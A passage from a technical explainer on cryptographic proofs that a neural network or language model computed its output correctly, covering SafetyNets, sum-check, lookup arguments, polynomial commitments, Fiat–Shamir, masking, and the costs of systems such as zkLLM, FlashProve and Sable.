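Comparing two numbers requires an even larger prime, because their difference can wrap around. Modulo 101, subtracting −40 from 40 gives 80, which stands for −21, so a test based only on the sign of the difference would wrongly show 40 to be smaller than −40. *ZKBoost* therefore requires both numbers to be below a quarter of the prime.

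When the prover supplies some of the values, such as the quotient and remainder above, it can also use wrap-around to cheat. According to *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, wrapped values can satisfy the same equations as correct ones, and proving frameworks add range checks to exclude them. In SafetyNets, the weights and the input determine every value, so the server cannot cheat this way.

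### The chance of missing a wrong answer

Ghodsi and colleagues prove that a wrong answer passes with a probability of at most

3b(n₀ + n₁ + … + n_L)/p

where b is the number of inputs in the batch, n₀ is the size of an input and n₁ to n_L are the sizes of the layers. The speech network has 1,845 inputs, three layers of 2,000 neurons and 183 outputs, which add up to 8,028. With b = 2,048 the numerator is about 49.3 million. For p = 2⁶¹ − 1, the bound is about 1 in 47 billion. For 2¹²⁷ − 1, the prime that this network needed for accuracy, it is about 1 in 2¹⁰¹.

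The formula is very conservative. For each layer of 2,000 neurons, the proof uses 3·2,048·2,000, or 12.3 million, for the squaring step. The general sum-check bound gives only 3 for each of the 22 rounds, or 66 in total.

### Accuracy and speed

Ghodsi and colleagues trained networks for two digit-reading tasks and one speech task. The digit networks have two convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights across the whole image, and one ordinary layer. On all three tasks, networks that square their totals did about as well as the same networks with ReLU. The squaring networks also learned faster, but the researchers had to cap the size of the training updates because squaring can make them very large.

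| Task | Test error with whole numbers | Prime | Lower error cited in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.63% | 2⁶¹ − 1 | 0.45% |
| Digits on a noisy background | 4.67% | 2⁶¹ − 1 | none |
| Speech sounds (TIMIT) | 25.7% | 2¹²⁷ − 1 | 18.5%, from nine networks combined |

The paper calls the MNIST and TIMIT results state of the art, which is generous given the last column. Its abstract also gives an accuracy of 75.22% for speech, but an error of 25.7% means 74.3%. Rounding to whole numbers may have lowered the accuracy, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

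For the speech network, the researchers timed batches of 256 to 2,048 inputs on a laptop processor. For the client, checking the proof was 8 to 82 times faster than running the network, and the speedup grew with batch size. Producing the proof added 5% to the server's running time. The client and server exchanged less than 8 KB for the largest batch. Adding up the paper's formulas for each layer gives 506 field elements, or 8,096 bytes at 16 bytes each.

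Both comparisons use the whole-number version of the network as the baseline, and arithmetic modulo a large prime is slow. In Thaler's tests, multiplying two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices took 18 seconds with ordinary 64-bit integers and 74 seconds modulo 2⁶¹ − 1. If the same ratio held here, the server would take about four times as long as with ordinary integers, and the client's advantage would shrink to a factor of between 2 and 20. A server with graphics chips built for ordinary low-precision arithmetic would slow down much more.

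### Why the proof cost so little

The proof itself still took little time, mostly because of Thaler's protocol for matrix products. His more general method, which accounts for every addition and multiplication, took 38 seconds to prove a 512 × 512 product that took 6 seconds to compute. The special protocol added only 0.13 seconds to the computation of a 2,048 × 2,048 product. The proof needs only the matrices' entries, which are far fewer than the multiplications, so the server can use any method to multiply them.

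This saving depends on the batch size. Running 2,048 inputs through a layer with 2,000 × 2,000 weights takes about 8.2 billion multiplications, while the work of the proof is proportional to about 8 million matrix entries. With a single input, the layer takes only 4 million multiplications, and the proof still has to go through all 4 million weights, so proving the output would take at least as much work as computing it.

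The client has the same problem. She has to evaluate the extension of every weight matrix, which means reading all 12 million weights of the speech network once per batch. This is little work per input in a batch of 2,048, but for one input it is at least as much work as running the network, so an applicant with a single loan application saves no work.

SafetyNets also saves work because the client and the server both know the weights and the input. The server doesn't have to commit to the weights or prove that the ones it uses match a commitment, and the client still knows which model produced the answers. The server also doesn't have to mask or encrypt anything. A lender that wants to keep its model secret from clients can't use SafetyNets, because the client needs the weights.

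Finally, the networks were small. A language model with 70 billion weights has nearly 6,000 times as many as the speech network, and the client would have to read all 70 billion.

### What the reviewers objected to

NIPS (now NeurIPS) published the paper by Ghodsi and colleagues along with its three reviews. One reviewer put it below the bar for acceptance, finding it a rather direct application of known methods to a restricted class of networks. The reviewer's third objection, which they considered perhaps the most important, was that the client shouldn't care how the network was trained, since the server could just send it to her and she could test it on a few labelled examples.

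This objection doesn't apply, because SafetyNets checks the network's answers, not its training. The client already has the network, and she can't find out by testing it whether the server ran it on her data.

Instead of checking the proof, the verifier could rerun some of the inputs herself. At the largest batch size, checking the proof takes about as much work as rerunning 25 of the 2,048 inputs. If the server had used a different network for the whole batch, rerunning one input would almost certainly expose it, because the arithmetic is exact and the scores wouldn't match. But if malware changed a single answer, such as a face-recognition result that lets one person into a building, rerunning 25 inputs would catch it only 1.2% of the time. The proof is therefore mainly useful against this kind of targeted tampering.

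Another reviewer asked how accurate the networks would be without scaling and rounding. The published paper doesn't include that comparison, but its measurements show the error levelling off once the scale reaches 16, which suggests that rounding reduces accuracy only slightly beyond that point.

The remaining reviewer asked whether squaring also works on harder image datasets, such as CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and in larger networks. *On Polynomial Approximations for Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable ReLU Networks* (2020) later found that plain squaring was not good enough to replace ReLU on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, although another degree-2 polynomial did much better.

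Depth was a bigger obstacle. *Sisyphus* (2021) trained networks that use only quadratic activations by having them imitate a ReLU network layer by layer. This worked for up to 11 layers, but in deeper networks small differences in the early layers grew until training failed. A polynomial resembles ReLU only within a limited range, and once a value leaves that range, each later layer pushes it further out. *Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions* (2023) found that this can completely destroy a network's accuracy unless training is changed. Preliminary results in *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) suggest that a polynomial may reasonably replace the usual activation function in transformers and in some newer image networks, which apply activation functions less often.

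The same reviewer asked whether SafetyNets could be combined with CryptoNets, which runs a network on encrypted inputs, to add privacy. CryptoNets restricts activation functions in the same way as SafetyNets but doesn't check the server's work. Its client spends about 600 seconds on a batch of 4,096 digits, mostly on encryption, compared with less than 10 seconds for SafetyNets. Ghodsi and colleagues left the combination to future work.

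Sum-check by itself does not keep the prover's data secret (ZKProof, 2020), but cryptographers have combined it with commitments to build short proofs that do. According to Thaler's *The Sum-Check Protocol over Fields of Small Characteristic*, the short non-interactive proofs with the fastest known provers are built on sum-check.

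## Extending proofs to standard activations, secret weights and public checking

With SafetyNets, a lender would have to train its network with quadratic activations, give its weights to every applicant and answer each applicant's random challenges in real time. Each exchange would convince only the applicant who took part. Later systems still use sum-check but remove these restrictions, which requires more work from the prover.

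### Looking activations up in a table

No low-degree polynomial computes ReLU, but a prover can show that every pair of input and output appears in a table of correct pairs. For inputs from −2 to 1, the table has four rows. Suppose a layer has four neurons with totals 1, −1, 1 and 0. The prover commits to the pairs (1, 1), (−1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and to the number of times each row occurs among them. The verifier then picks a random β and combines each pair into one number, the input plus β times the output. With β = 10 and arithmetic modulo 101, the rows become:

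| Input | ReLU output | Combined number | Times it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 99 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 2 |

A method known as LogUp, which Haböck (2023) introduced in *Multivariate lookups based on logarithmic derivatives*, compares two sums of fractions. The left side has one fraction for each neuron and the right side has one for each row:

1/(Z − 11) + 1/(Z − 100) + 1/(Z − 11) + 1/Z = 0/(Z − 99) + 1/(Z − 100) + 1/Z + 2/(Z − 11)

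The verifier picks a random Z. At Z = 5, both sides equal 64.

Suppose the prover falsely claims that ReLU(−1) = 1. That pair combines to 9, which isn't in the table. The left side now contains 1/(Z − 9), and no choice of counts can produce that fraction on the right side. At Z = 5, the left side becomes 72. Whatever counts the prover committed to, the two sides agree for at most 4 of the 96 values of Z that make every denominator nonzero.

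The prover must commit to the counts before it learns Z. If it knew that Z would be 5, it could claim that the row for input 0 occurs 41 times instead of once, and both sides would equal 72. It must not know β in advance either. With β = 1, the false pair would combine to 0, the same number as the row for input 0.

LogUp also needs a prime larger than the number of lookups. If the proof contained the same false claim for 101 neurons, the fractions would add up to 101/(Z − 9), which is 0 modulo 101, and the error would go undetected. This limits fast systems that use small primes. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for language models, uses a 31-bit prime but needs about 700 billion lookups to prove one long text, so it splits them into chunks of at most 2³⁰, each with its own counts. Eagen and Haböck (2024) describe a way to avoid the limit.

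The older way to prove ReLU is to split each number into binary digits. In *ZKML*, Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues (2024) compare this with lookups for proofs that arrange all values in a grid. Splitting a b-bit number takes b + 2 cells. A lookup takes two cells but needs a table of 2ᵇ rows. For a single 16-bit ReLU in an otherwise full grid, they find it most efficient to split the number using existing constraints, which takes 32 rows. For 2¹⁸ ReLUs, that method would take 8.4 million rows, while lookups need one row per ReLU.

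A table for 32-bit inputs would have 4.3 billion rows. Peng and colleagues describe how to avoid this by cutting long inputs into pieces of 5 to 12 bits. For example, a 24-bit number can be cut into two 12-bit pieces that use the same table of 4,096 rows.

Rounding also uses tables. In the earlier division of 55 by 16, a lookup in a 16-row table shows that the remainder lies between 0 and 15.

Softmax combines these steps. Take the scores 2, 1 and 0:

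1. The prover subtracts each score from the largest, which gives 0, 1 and 2.
2. It looks up e⁰, e⁻¹ and e⁻² in a table. In units of 1/1,024, which Sable also uses, these are 1,024, 377 and 139.
3. It adds them to get 1,540.
4. It divides each by the total. For the first score, in thousandths, 1,024,000 = 664·1,540 + 1,440, so the probability is 66.4%. The exact value is 66.5%.

Tables can be accurate enough for language models. In *NanoZK*, Wang (2026) used 16-bit tables for softmax and other functions in three models, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, changed by less than 0.0001. Replacing the tables with degree-7 polynomials, using a simple fit, raised perplexity by 106% to 136%. Wang cites changes of only 0.05% to 0.5% for a system whose designers tuned the polynomials to the model.

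### Proving facts about weights the verifier can't see

In the small example from SafetyNets, the client finished checking a matrix product by computing W(3, 4) = 11 from the weights. If the weights are secret, the prover has to give her this value and a proof that it is correct.

A polynomial commitment, which Arc also uses, provides that reason. The prover publishes a short commitment that fixes the whole polynomial, and can later open it at any point the verifier picks by sending the polynomial's value there with a proof that the value is correct. Like any commitment to a secret, the commitment must be binding and hiding. A regulator could sign it in place of an ordinary hash of the weights, and every later proof would refer to the certified model.

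Polynomial commitments can be built from a Merkle tree and an error-correcting code. The weights in the example are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Working modulo 17 this time, the prover treats them as the coefficients of f(X) = 1 + 2X + 3X² + 4X³ and computes f at eight points:

| X | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(X) | 10 | 15 | 7 | 13 | 15 | 11 | 6 | 16 |

This is a Reed–Solomon code. Two different polynomials of degree 3 or less agree at most at three points, so changing any weight changes at least five of the eight values. The prover puts the eight values into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. A spot check of a plain hash tree of weights would probably miss one altered weight, but the code spreads the change over most of the leaves.

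To open the commitment at (3, 4), the prover folds the table in half twice. The values at X and −X give two numbers:

- E = (f(X) + f(−X))/2, which depends only on the weights 1 and 3.
- O = (f(X) − f(−X))/(2X), which depends only on the weights 2 and 4.

The prover replaces the pair with (1 − 4)·E + 4·O. For X = 1, E is 4 and O is 6, so the new value is 12. The four pairs give 12, 16, 15 and 11, which encode the shorter list 5, 7. The prover commits to this table too and folds it again, using 3 instead of 4. Both remaining values are 11, which is W(3, 4).

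The verifier picks a random place, asks for each table's values there and checks the folding. If the prover claimed 12 instead of 11, it would have to falsify at least one of the two entries in each pair of the four-value table, so a check would catch it at least half the time. Forty independent checks would miss it less than once in a trillion times. Sable checks 153 places. By this stage the prover already knows the point (3, 4) and could prepare for it, so real systems fold with fresh random numbers instead and run another sum-check to connect the result to the claimed value.

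KZG, the main alternative to this hash-based method, uses a single point on an elliptic curve as its commitment. The verifier checks an opening with a pairing, an operation that can test whether hidden numbers multiply correctly. KZG's setup needs a secret number, and anyone who knew that number could forge openings. Chen and colleagues use a setup that more than 75 people contributed to and that works for every model and proof. They also support the inner-product argument (IPA), which uses curves without a pairing or a secret setup.

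| | KZG | IPA | Hash-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret setup | Yes, once | No | No |
| Proof size | Very small, whatever the size of the polynomial | Larger | Much larger |
| Checking | Fast | Slower | Many hashes |
| Committing | Slow | Slow | Faster, and works with small primes |
| Large quantum computer | Could forge openings | Could forge openings | No known attack |

In practice, hash-based proofs are much larger than pairing-based ones. Sable's hash-based proofs take 106 to 477 MiB for models with about 30 billion parameters. Proofs from zkLLM, which uses pairings, take 126 KB in Wang's comparison at the scale of GPT-2, a far smaller model. However, an elliptic-curve commitment takes the equivalent of several hundred multiplications for each number, according to *Improving logarithmic derivative lookups using GKR* (Papini and Haböck, 2023).

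### Replacing the verifier's random numbers with a hash

The Fiat–Shamir transform removes the client from the exchange, so the finished proof can convince outsiders too. The prover hashes the claim and everything it has committed to or sent so far to produce the next challenge.

In the lookup example, Z becomes the hash of a record that includes the commitment to the counts. If the prover changes a count from 1 to 41, Z changes too, and 41 almost certainly doesn't work for the new Z. The finished proof is a file that the verifier checks by recomputing the hashes and repeating the client's usual tests.

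A prover facing a live client has one attempt, but if a hash supplies the challenge, the prover can change some detail and retry until it gets a convenient one. As Solberg notes, Q attempts raise the chance of success by up to a factor of Q. For the speech network, SafetyNets with the smaller prime limited the chance of success in one attempt to 1 in 47 billion. That is low enough for a live exchange, but a graphics chip can compute 47 billion hashes in seconds. Sable's error is 2⁻¹⁰³, so even 2⁶⁰ attempts would succeed with probability at most 2⁻⁴³.

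The hash must cover every earlier message. If the prover left the counts out of the hash, it could learn Z before choosing them, and the trick with 41 would work again. The security argument also assumes that the hash behaves like a random function. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) points out that this assumption can fail for circuits deep enough to compute the hash themselves.

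An applicant who was refused a loan can take a proof stored in a file to a court, which can check it without the lender's help. A regulator can check last year's decisions in the same way, and any number of verifiers can check the same proof. But they all need to know the statement being proved, which normally includes the model's input, in this case the loan application. NanoZK lets the prover commit to the input, so that an auditor sees only the commitment. The provider still sees the input because it runs the model.

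### Masking what the proof reveals

Sum-check as described so far leaks information about the weights and the values inside the network. The layer in the earlier example has totals 1 and 3, so its extension is 1 + 2x. A verifier who learns that the extension equals 5 at x = 2 has one equation in the two secret totals, and a value at a second point would reveal both totals.

To prevent this, the prover adds a random multiple of x(1 − x), which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1. With 30 as the random number, the masked polynomial is 1 + 2x + 30x(1 − x). It still equals 1 at x = 0 and 3 at x = 1, the points that represent neurons, so the equations between layers still hold there. At x = 2 it equals 46 modulo 101 instead of 5, and any other value was equally likely. One random number hides one value, so the mask needs enough random numbers to cover every point at which the verifier sees the polynomial.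 In Sanjaya and colleagues' formula, a mask for two points has seven random coefficients.

The polynomials that the prover sends in each round of sum-check also leak information. In the matrix example, the server sent 70 + 24x + 2x², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 166. To hide this polynomial, the prover first commits to a random one, say 13 + 40x + 7x², and states that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 73. The verifier picks a random multiplier, say 2. The prover then sends the real polynomial plus twice the random one, and the verifier checks that the values of this sum at 0 and 1 add up to 166 + 2·73. She learns nothing about the real polynomial except the total she already had. The prover must state the 73 before it knows the multiplier, because otherwise it could use the random polynomial to cover up a false total.

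The openings of the commitment need masking as well, but Sable doesn't mask them. Each proof reveals every column of weights at 153 random places out of about 4 million, and half of the places are enough to compute the whole column. Solberg calculates that somebody who collected about 19,000 proofs could recover the entire model, and therefore recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the weights, but Solberg reports that one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches, presumably because each proof uses up some of the commitment's randomness.

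Masking doesn't hide the network's architecture. Chen and colleagues require the provider to reveal it, and Sanjaya and colleagues assume the client knows it.

### From image classifiers to language models

*zkCNN* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) combines most of these techniques for image classifiers. Its sum-check for convolutions adds prover work that grows more slowly than the work of computing the convolution, and *zkCNN* also handles ReLU and max pooling. For VGG16, which has 15 million weights, the 341 KB proof took 88.3 seconds to produce and 59.3 milliseconds to check. The paper reports that proving was 1,264 times faster than in earlier schemes. The same method can prove a secret model's accuracy on a public dataset, and the paper tested this on 20 images.

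Mystique, which Weng, Yang and colleagues also published in 2021, addressed the mismatch between the arithmetic that suits matrix products and the binary operations that suit comparisons. Solberg describes it as an interactive zero-knowledge system that converts values between arithmetic and binary forms. Because it is interactive, its proofs convince only the verifier who takes part.

ZKML, from Chen and colleagues, supports more kinds of models than earlier systems of this kind, which by their account handled only convolutional networks. It compiles a model written in the machine-learning framework TensorFlow into a circuit for an existing proof system. It has ready-made circuit components for softmax, division and other operations, and searches for the fastest way to arrange them, which can change performance by a factor of up to 24. ZKML produced proofs for Twitter's recommendation model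 and for a small version of GPT-2, which was the largest model it could handle with less than 1 terabyte of memory.

*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) went back to purpose-built protocols. It introduced a lookup method that works on whole tables of numbers at once, so graphics chips can process it in parallel, and a separate protocol for attention, the operation by which a language model relates each word to earlier ones. Using both, it proved the output of models with up to 13 billion parameters in about 15 minutes.

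### Where the remaining cost comes from

The SafetyNets prover made no commitments. A prover with secret weights and lookups has to commit to the weights once and, for every answer, to many intermediate values, such as quotients, remainders and the counts for each lookup table. In simpler versions of LogUp, it also commits to a value for every fraction.

Papini and Haböck removed the need to commit to the fractions. Their prover adds the fractions in pairs, using a/b + c/d = (ad + cb)/(bd), until one fraction is left, and GKR checks each level of the resulting tree. Only the counts still need a commitment. From operation counts, they expected this to make the prover at least ten times faster with elliptic-curve commitments and two to ten times faster with hash-based ones.

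Memory is another bottleneck. Sanjaya and colleagues tested zkGPT (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) and found that adding processor threads stopped helping after 16, because the threads were waiting for data from main memory. For 256 tokens, the prover needed 532 GB of memory. On a machine with 192 processor cores, proving GPT-2's output for 64 tokens took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long as running the model, which took 0.095 seconds. Qu and colleagues report less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, but the two papers probably used different input lengths and hardware.

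Fiat–Shamir also forces the prover to prove the layers one at a time, because each challenge is a hash of all earlier messages.

Sanjaya and colleagues avoid this by splitting the network into parts and proving each separately. The prover first runs the model and commits to the values passed between parts. The proofs for two neighbouring parts open the same commitment, one for its output and the other for its input. Since the commitment is binding, both proofs must use the same values, and the prover doesn't need an extra proof to link them. The mask on each commitment needs enough randomness for both openings, or for three if a later part also uses the values.

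With 12 parts, their system, zkComposer, was 2.9 times faster than zkGPT on 16 cores and 4.8 times faster on 192. Cutting the text into segments as well raised the speedup to 6.8 times. If that speedup applied to the 64-token measurement, the proof would still take over 200 times as long as running the model. A prover short of memory can instead make the proofs one after another, which reduced peak memory by a factor of up to 8.1. More parts don't always help, because each boundary adds a commitment and the slowest part determines the total time.

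Wang's NanoZK gives each layer two proofs of 3.2 to 3.7 KB each, or about 83 KB for 12 layers. Commitments to the values between layers link the proofs. The verifier hashes these commitments into a chain herself, so the prover doesn't have to prove the hashing. The measured times are for small networks. Proving one full layer took 94 seconds on a processor when each token was represented by 128 numbers. GPT-2 uses 768 numbers per token, and for that size Wang projects 68 seconds per layer, and about two minutes for all 12 layers on 12 graphics chips. On one processor, proving the layers in parallel was only 2.66 times faster than proving them in sequence, because the parallel proofs competed for the same memory cache.

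Separate proofs also allow partial checks. An auditor who verifies a random half of the layers has a 50% chance of finding a change confined to one layer, provided she picks the layers after the provider publishes its commitments. Checking every proof can be slow. Wang projects that checking them in sequence would take about six minutes for a model the size of GPT-2.

A prover can reduce the verifier's work by checking separate proofs and then proving that it checked them. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Yunxiao Wang, 2025) describes a system that splits each matrix product into small segments, proves them one by one and merges the proofs in pairs. The final proof's size and checking time do not depend on the size of the model.

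## Proofs of language-model inference: what they state and what they cost

With these techniques, researchers can now generate proofs for single answers from models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Not long ago this seemed infeasible. *TopLoc* (2025), which proposes a kind of check that takes less computation, estimated that proving a 2,000-token reply would take about 23 days and validating the proof another 18.

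Both numbers are close to 2,000 times what zkLLM needed for a model with 13 billion parameters. According to Solberg, zkLLM took 986 seconds to commit to that model and 803 seconds to prove a text of 2,048 tokens. Multiplied by 2,000, these times come to 22.8 and 18.6 days. If the estimate came from these figures, it was far too high, because the provider commits to a model only once and a single proof can cover the whole reply.

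A language model runs once for each new token when it writes a reply. The prover already has the finished reply, so it can run the model once over the whole text. That run gives the scores behind every token, because the model's scores at each position depend only on the text up to that position. If the prompt has three tokens and the reply two, the prover runs the model on the first four. The scores at position 3 must lead to the first token of the reply, and the scores at position 4 to the second. At zkLLM's speed, proving a 2,000-token text would take about 13 minutes.

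### Measured costs

The table compares zkLLM and zkGPT with two systems from November 2026, Anthropic's FlashProve and Solberg's Sable. Two of the models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer has many alternative blocks of weights but uses only a few for each token.

| System | Model and parameters | Hardware | Tokens and proving time | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights? | What the proof covers |
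|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion | One A100 | 2,048 in 803 s | Under 200 KB | – | Yes | One run, with approximated softmax and activations |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 124 million | 16 processor cores | 21.8 s, number of tokens not stated | – | – | Yes | One run, with approximated softmax and activations |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion, of which a token uses 16 billion | One H100 | 24 texts of 1,024 in 223 s | 18.8 MB per text | 17 s on 24 threads | Yes | By default, one token per text: the integer model's top choice |
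| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 in 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s on one core | No | The integer model's whole reply, with sampling and stopping |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 16,384 in 398 s | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s on one core | No | The same |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 30.5 billion, of which a token uses 3.3 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 in 84.7 s | 106.2 MiB | 20.2 s on one core | No | The same |

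Solberg also divides each proving time by the number of tokens and the number of parameters that a token uses. On this measure, zkLLM takes 30 trillionths of a second, FlashProve 0.56, and Sable 0.48 to 0.75 on Qwen2.5-32B. The gain comes partly from newer hardware, since Sable's graphics chip has 3.5 times as many cores as zkLLM's. Sable also saves work by not hiding anything. It takes much longer on the mixture of experts, 3.4 to 6.3 trillionths, partly because its proof has to cover the commitment to all 30.5 billion weights, although each token uses only a tenth of them.

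Longer texts take more work per token, because attention compares each token with every earlier one. One text of 16,384 tokens involves about four times as many comparisons as four texts of 4,096 tokens. Sable took 398 seconds for the long text and 253 seconds for the four short ones together. FlashProve's texts are only 1,024 tokens long, which keeps attention a small part of the work, so it would be slower per token on a long conversation.

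Solberg estimates that a Sable proof costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens and 28 cents for 16,384, assuming the graphics chip rents for $2.50 an hour. If an H100 rented for the same price, FlashProve's proof of a 1,024-token text would cost about 0.65 cents.

Attestable, a start-up that launched in August 2026 with $20 million in funding, also sells proofs of inference. It reports 53 to 77 tokens per second, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), but has not published its code. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the company describes its benchmarks as alpha results and currently limits texts to 16,000 tokens.

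### FlashProve

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. They released it on 2 November 2026 as open-source code, along with a machine-checked security proof of the protocol that does not cover the fast code. They tested it as follows:

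1. The provider commits to an integer version of Llama 4 Maverick with 4-bit weights. This takes about 39 minutes, and the client downloads the 6.5 MB commitment.
2. The prover collects 24 texts of 1,024 tokens and runs the integer model on them.
3. It proves the run, loading the weights one layer at a time. An 80 GB graphics chip is therefore enough, along with about 290 GB of ordinary memory.
4. Each client receives an 18.8 MB proof and checks it against the text and the commitment. This takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, and needs neither the weights nor a graphics chip.

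FlashProve's usual figure of 110 tokens per second is an average over a batch of 24 texts, which takes nearly four minutes. A client with a single request may therefore wait several minutes for a proof. FlashProve is still much faster than an earlier system, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's report on Anthropic's paper. At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve proves the same number in about nine seconds.

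The proof is about 4,600 times as long as the 1,024-token text, which takes up 4 KB at about four characters per token.

One commitment covers about 16 million requests, which matches the limit of 688,127 batches of 24 that Solberg reports. After that, the provider has to repeat the 39-minute preparation. A single graphics chip would take almost five years to reach this limit, but 1,000 chips would reach it in under two days. The new commitment presumably contains fresh randomness and so differs from the old one. A regulator that had signed the old commitment would have to sign the new one or get a proof that both hold the same weights.

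Proving takes far more computing than serving. Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, running an 8-bit version of the same model on eight H100 GPUs. Per GPU, proving took about 72 times as long across all runs and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load. A provider that kept 100 GPUs busy processing prompts would therefore need 7,200 to 9,400 more to prove all of that work.

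Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that that comparison counts only prompt processing. A server reads a prompt many tokens at a time but writes a reply one token at a time, which takes longer per token. The computation needed for the proof depends mainly on the length of the text, so the ratio should be lower for requests with long replies.

In Solberg's measurements, the slowdown from proving depends heavily on the baseline. Sable's proof of 4,096 tokens takes 50 times as long as the same work in Solberg's own serving program, but about 90 times as long as in SGLang, a faster program, running the 8-bit model. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ratio against Solberg's program is only 17, mainly because that program generates replies slowly with a mixture-of-experts model. Compared with prompt processing alone, the ratio is 41.

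The prototype is also limited to mixtures of experts and texts of at most 1,024 tokens, and it reveals the model's architecture. Anthropic warns that the time taken to produce a proof could leak information about the weights, a risk this version does not address.

### One token or a whole reply

By default, a FlashProve proof shows that one token is the integer model's top choice after a given text, but not where that text came from. If a provider uses a cheap model to write the first 299 tokens of a letter and runs the promised model only for the last one, the proof for the last token is still valid, because that token is the promised model's top choice after the other 299.

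To cover the letter this way, the provider would have to send 300 proofs, totaling 5.6 GB and taking about 46 minutes of computing. FlashProve also has an optional setting that checks every token of a stored reply with one proof, and Ticong reports that it was no slower in Anthropic's tests. This is plausible, since the prover has to run the model over the whole text anyway and only adds a few comparisons at the end.

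However, the optional setting also accepts tokens that were not the model's top choice, within limits that the user configures. As Ticong points out, passing such a test does not establish how the provider generated the text. FlashProve also does not check random sampling or whether the reply is complete. If a provider cuts a reply short, the remaining text still passes. For example, a letter that says "You may appeal, but only until Friday" would pass if it ended after "appeal".

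Sable proves a stricter statement, which covers every token of the reply and requires the reply to end with the model's stop token or reach the agreed maximum length. The statement also fixes the randomness used in sampling. The client sends a random number with her request, and both sides hash it with the prompt, the settings and the commitment to the weights to get the seed.

For example, suppose three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0 at the usual setting for randomness. Sable gives them weights of 4,096, 1,507 and 554, in units of 1/4,096 of the most likely word's weight. These add up to 6,157, and the seed determines a random number from 0 to 6,156, say 4,309. The first word covers the numbers up to 4,095 and the second covers 4,096 to 5,602, so the reply must continue with the second word. The proof checks that 4,309 lies in this range. A lender that preferred the third word could not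 draw a different number, because the same seed always gives the same one.

The lender could still refuse to answer until a client happened to send a random number that suited it. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals, or send their random number only after the server has committed to answering.

Checking the sampling adds 304 table lookups to the 108 billion in a 4,096-token proof and does not measurably change the proving time. The client has to see the entire text that the model read, so Sable cannot be used with a service that has a hidden system prompt. Its proofs also reveal some of the values inside the model, so about 19,000 proofs would expose a secret model's weights.

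The same leak limits when a provider can save money by batching texts into one proof. Proving four texts of 4,096 tokens together costs 4.4 cents per text instead of 6.4, but each client who checked the proof would see data derived from the others' prompts. Solberg therefore recommends batching only one client's texts, or texts for an auditor who is allowed to see them all.

Solberg plans to hide the weights and shrink the proof by adding a second proof that Sable's verifier would accept the first. So far Solberg has built only the part that proves the verifier's hashing, which would add about 6% to the proving time for 4,096 tokens.

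Both systems also depend on the client getting the model's commitment from somebody other than the provider. Otherwise, the provider could commit to a different model and prove that it ran that one. In Sable, this applies to the lookup tables and rounding rules as well as the weights, because a server that chose the tables could change what the model computes without changing the weights. For an open model, anyone can recompute the commitments from the published files.

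### Why one prompt can give two answers

A proof needs a computation with exactly one correct result. Ordinary language-model services do not provide such a computation, because the result depends on the order of the rounding steps. The order also affects the result when a publisher compresses a model.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. The score for "approve" is the sum of 10.0 and six contributions of 0.04, and the score for "refuse" is 10.1. If the computer adds the contributions to 10.0 one at a time, each step gives 10.04, which rounds back to 10.0, and "refuse" wins. If it adds the contributions together first, it gets 0.24. Adding that to 10.0 gives 10.24, which rounds to 10.2, and "approve" wins.

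A graphics chip splits long sums among many units and then combines their partial results. How it does this depends on the kernel, the low-level routine for each operation, and on the batch size, which changes with the number of simultaneous requests. An applicant could therefore get a different answer because other people were using the service. A single changed token also changes the text the model reads next, so the rest of the reply may differ too.

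Providers can remove much of this variation. A commenter on the forum post *a system overview for near term low trust ии compute* says that common serving programs normally give the same results under fixed conditions, and that the code for DeepSeek v4 does so whatever the batch. But a repeatable computation can still take a lot of computation to prove. In Qwen2.5-32B, whose layers pass on 5,120 numbers for each token, one output of a matrix product can be a sum of 5,120 terms. A proof about floating-point arithmetic would have to check the rounding after each addition, in the right order, for every output.

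### A model in whole numbers

FlashProve and Sable avoid this by replacing the model with an integer version. In Sable, the weights and the inputs they multiply are integers from −127 to 127. A product of two such integers is at most 16,129 in magnitude, so a sum of 32,768 products stays below 2²⁹ and fits in Sable's 31-bit field. The sum is exact in any order, and the prover has to prove only one rounding per output.

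The rounding still reduces accuracy. Before each matrix product, Sable divides a row of numbers by the smallest power of two that brings them all within the range, then rounds the results. If a row contains 900, 310 and −5, it divides by 8, because 900/4 would be too large. Rounding gives 113, 39 and −1, which represent 904, 312 and −8. The largest number changes by under half a percent, but −5 changes by more than 50%. One very large value in a row therefore makes the small ones much less accurate.

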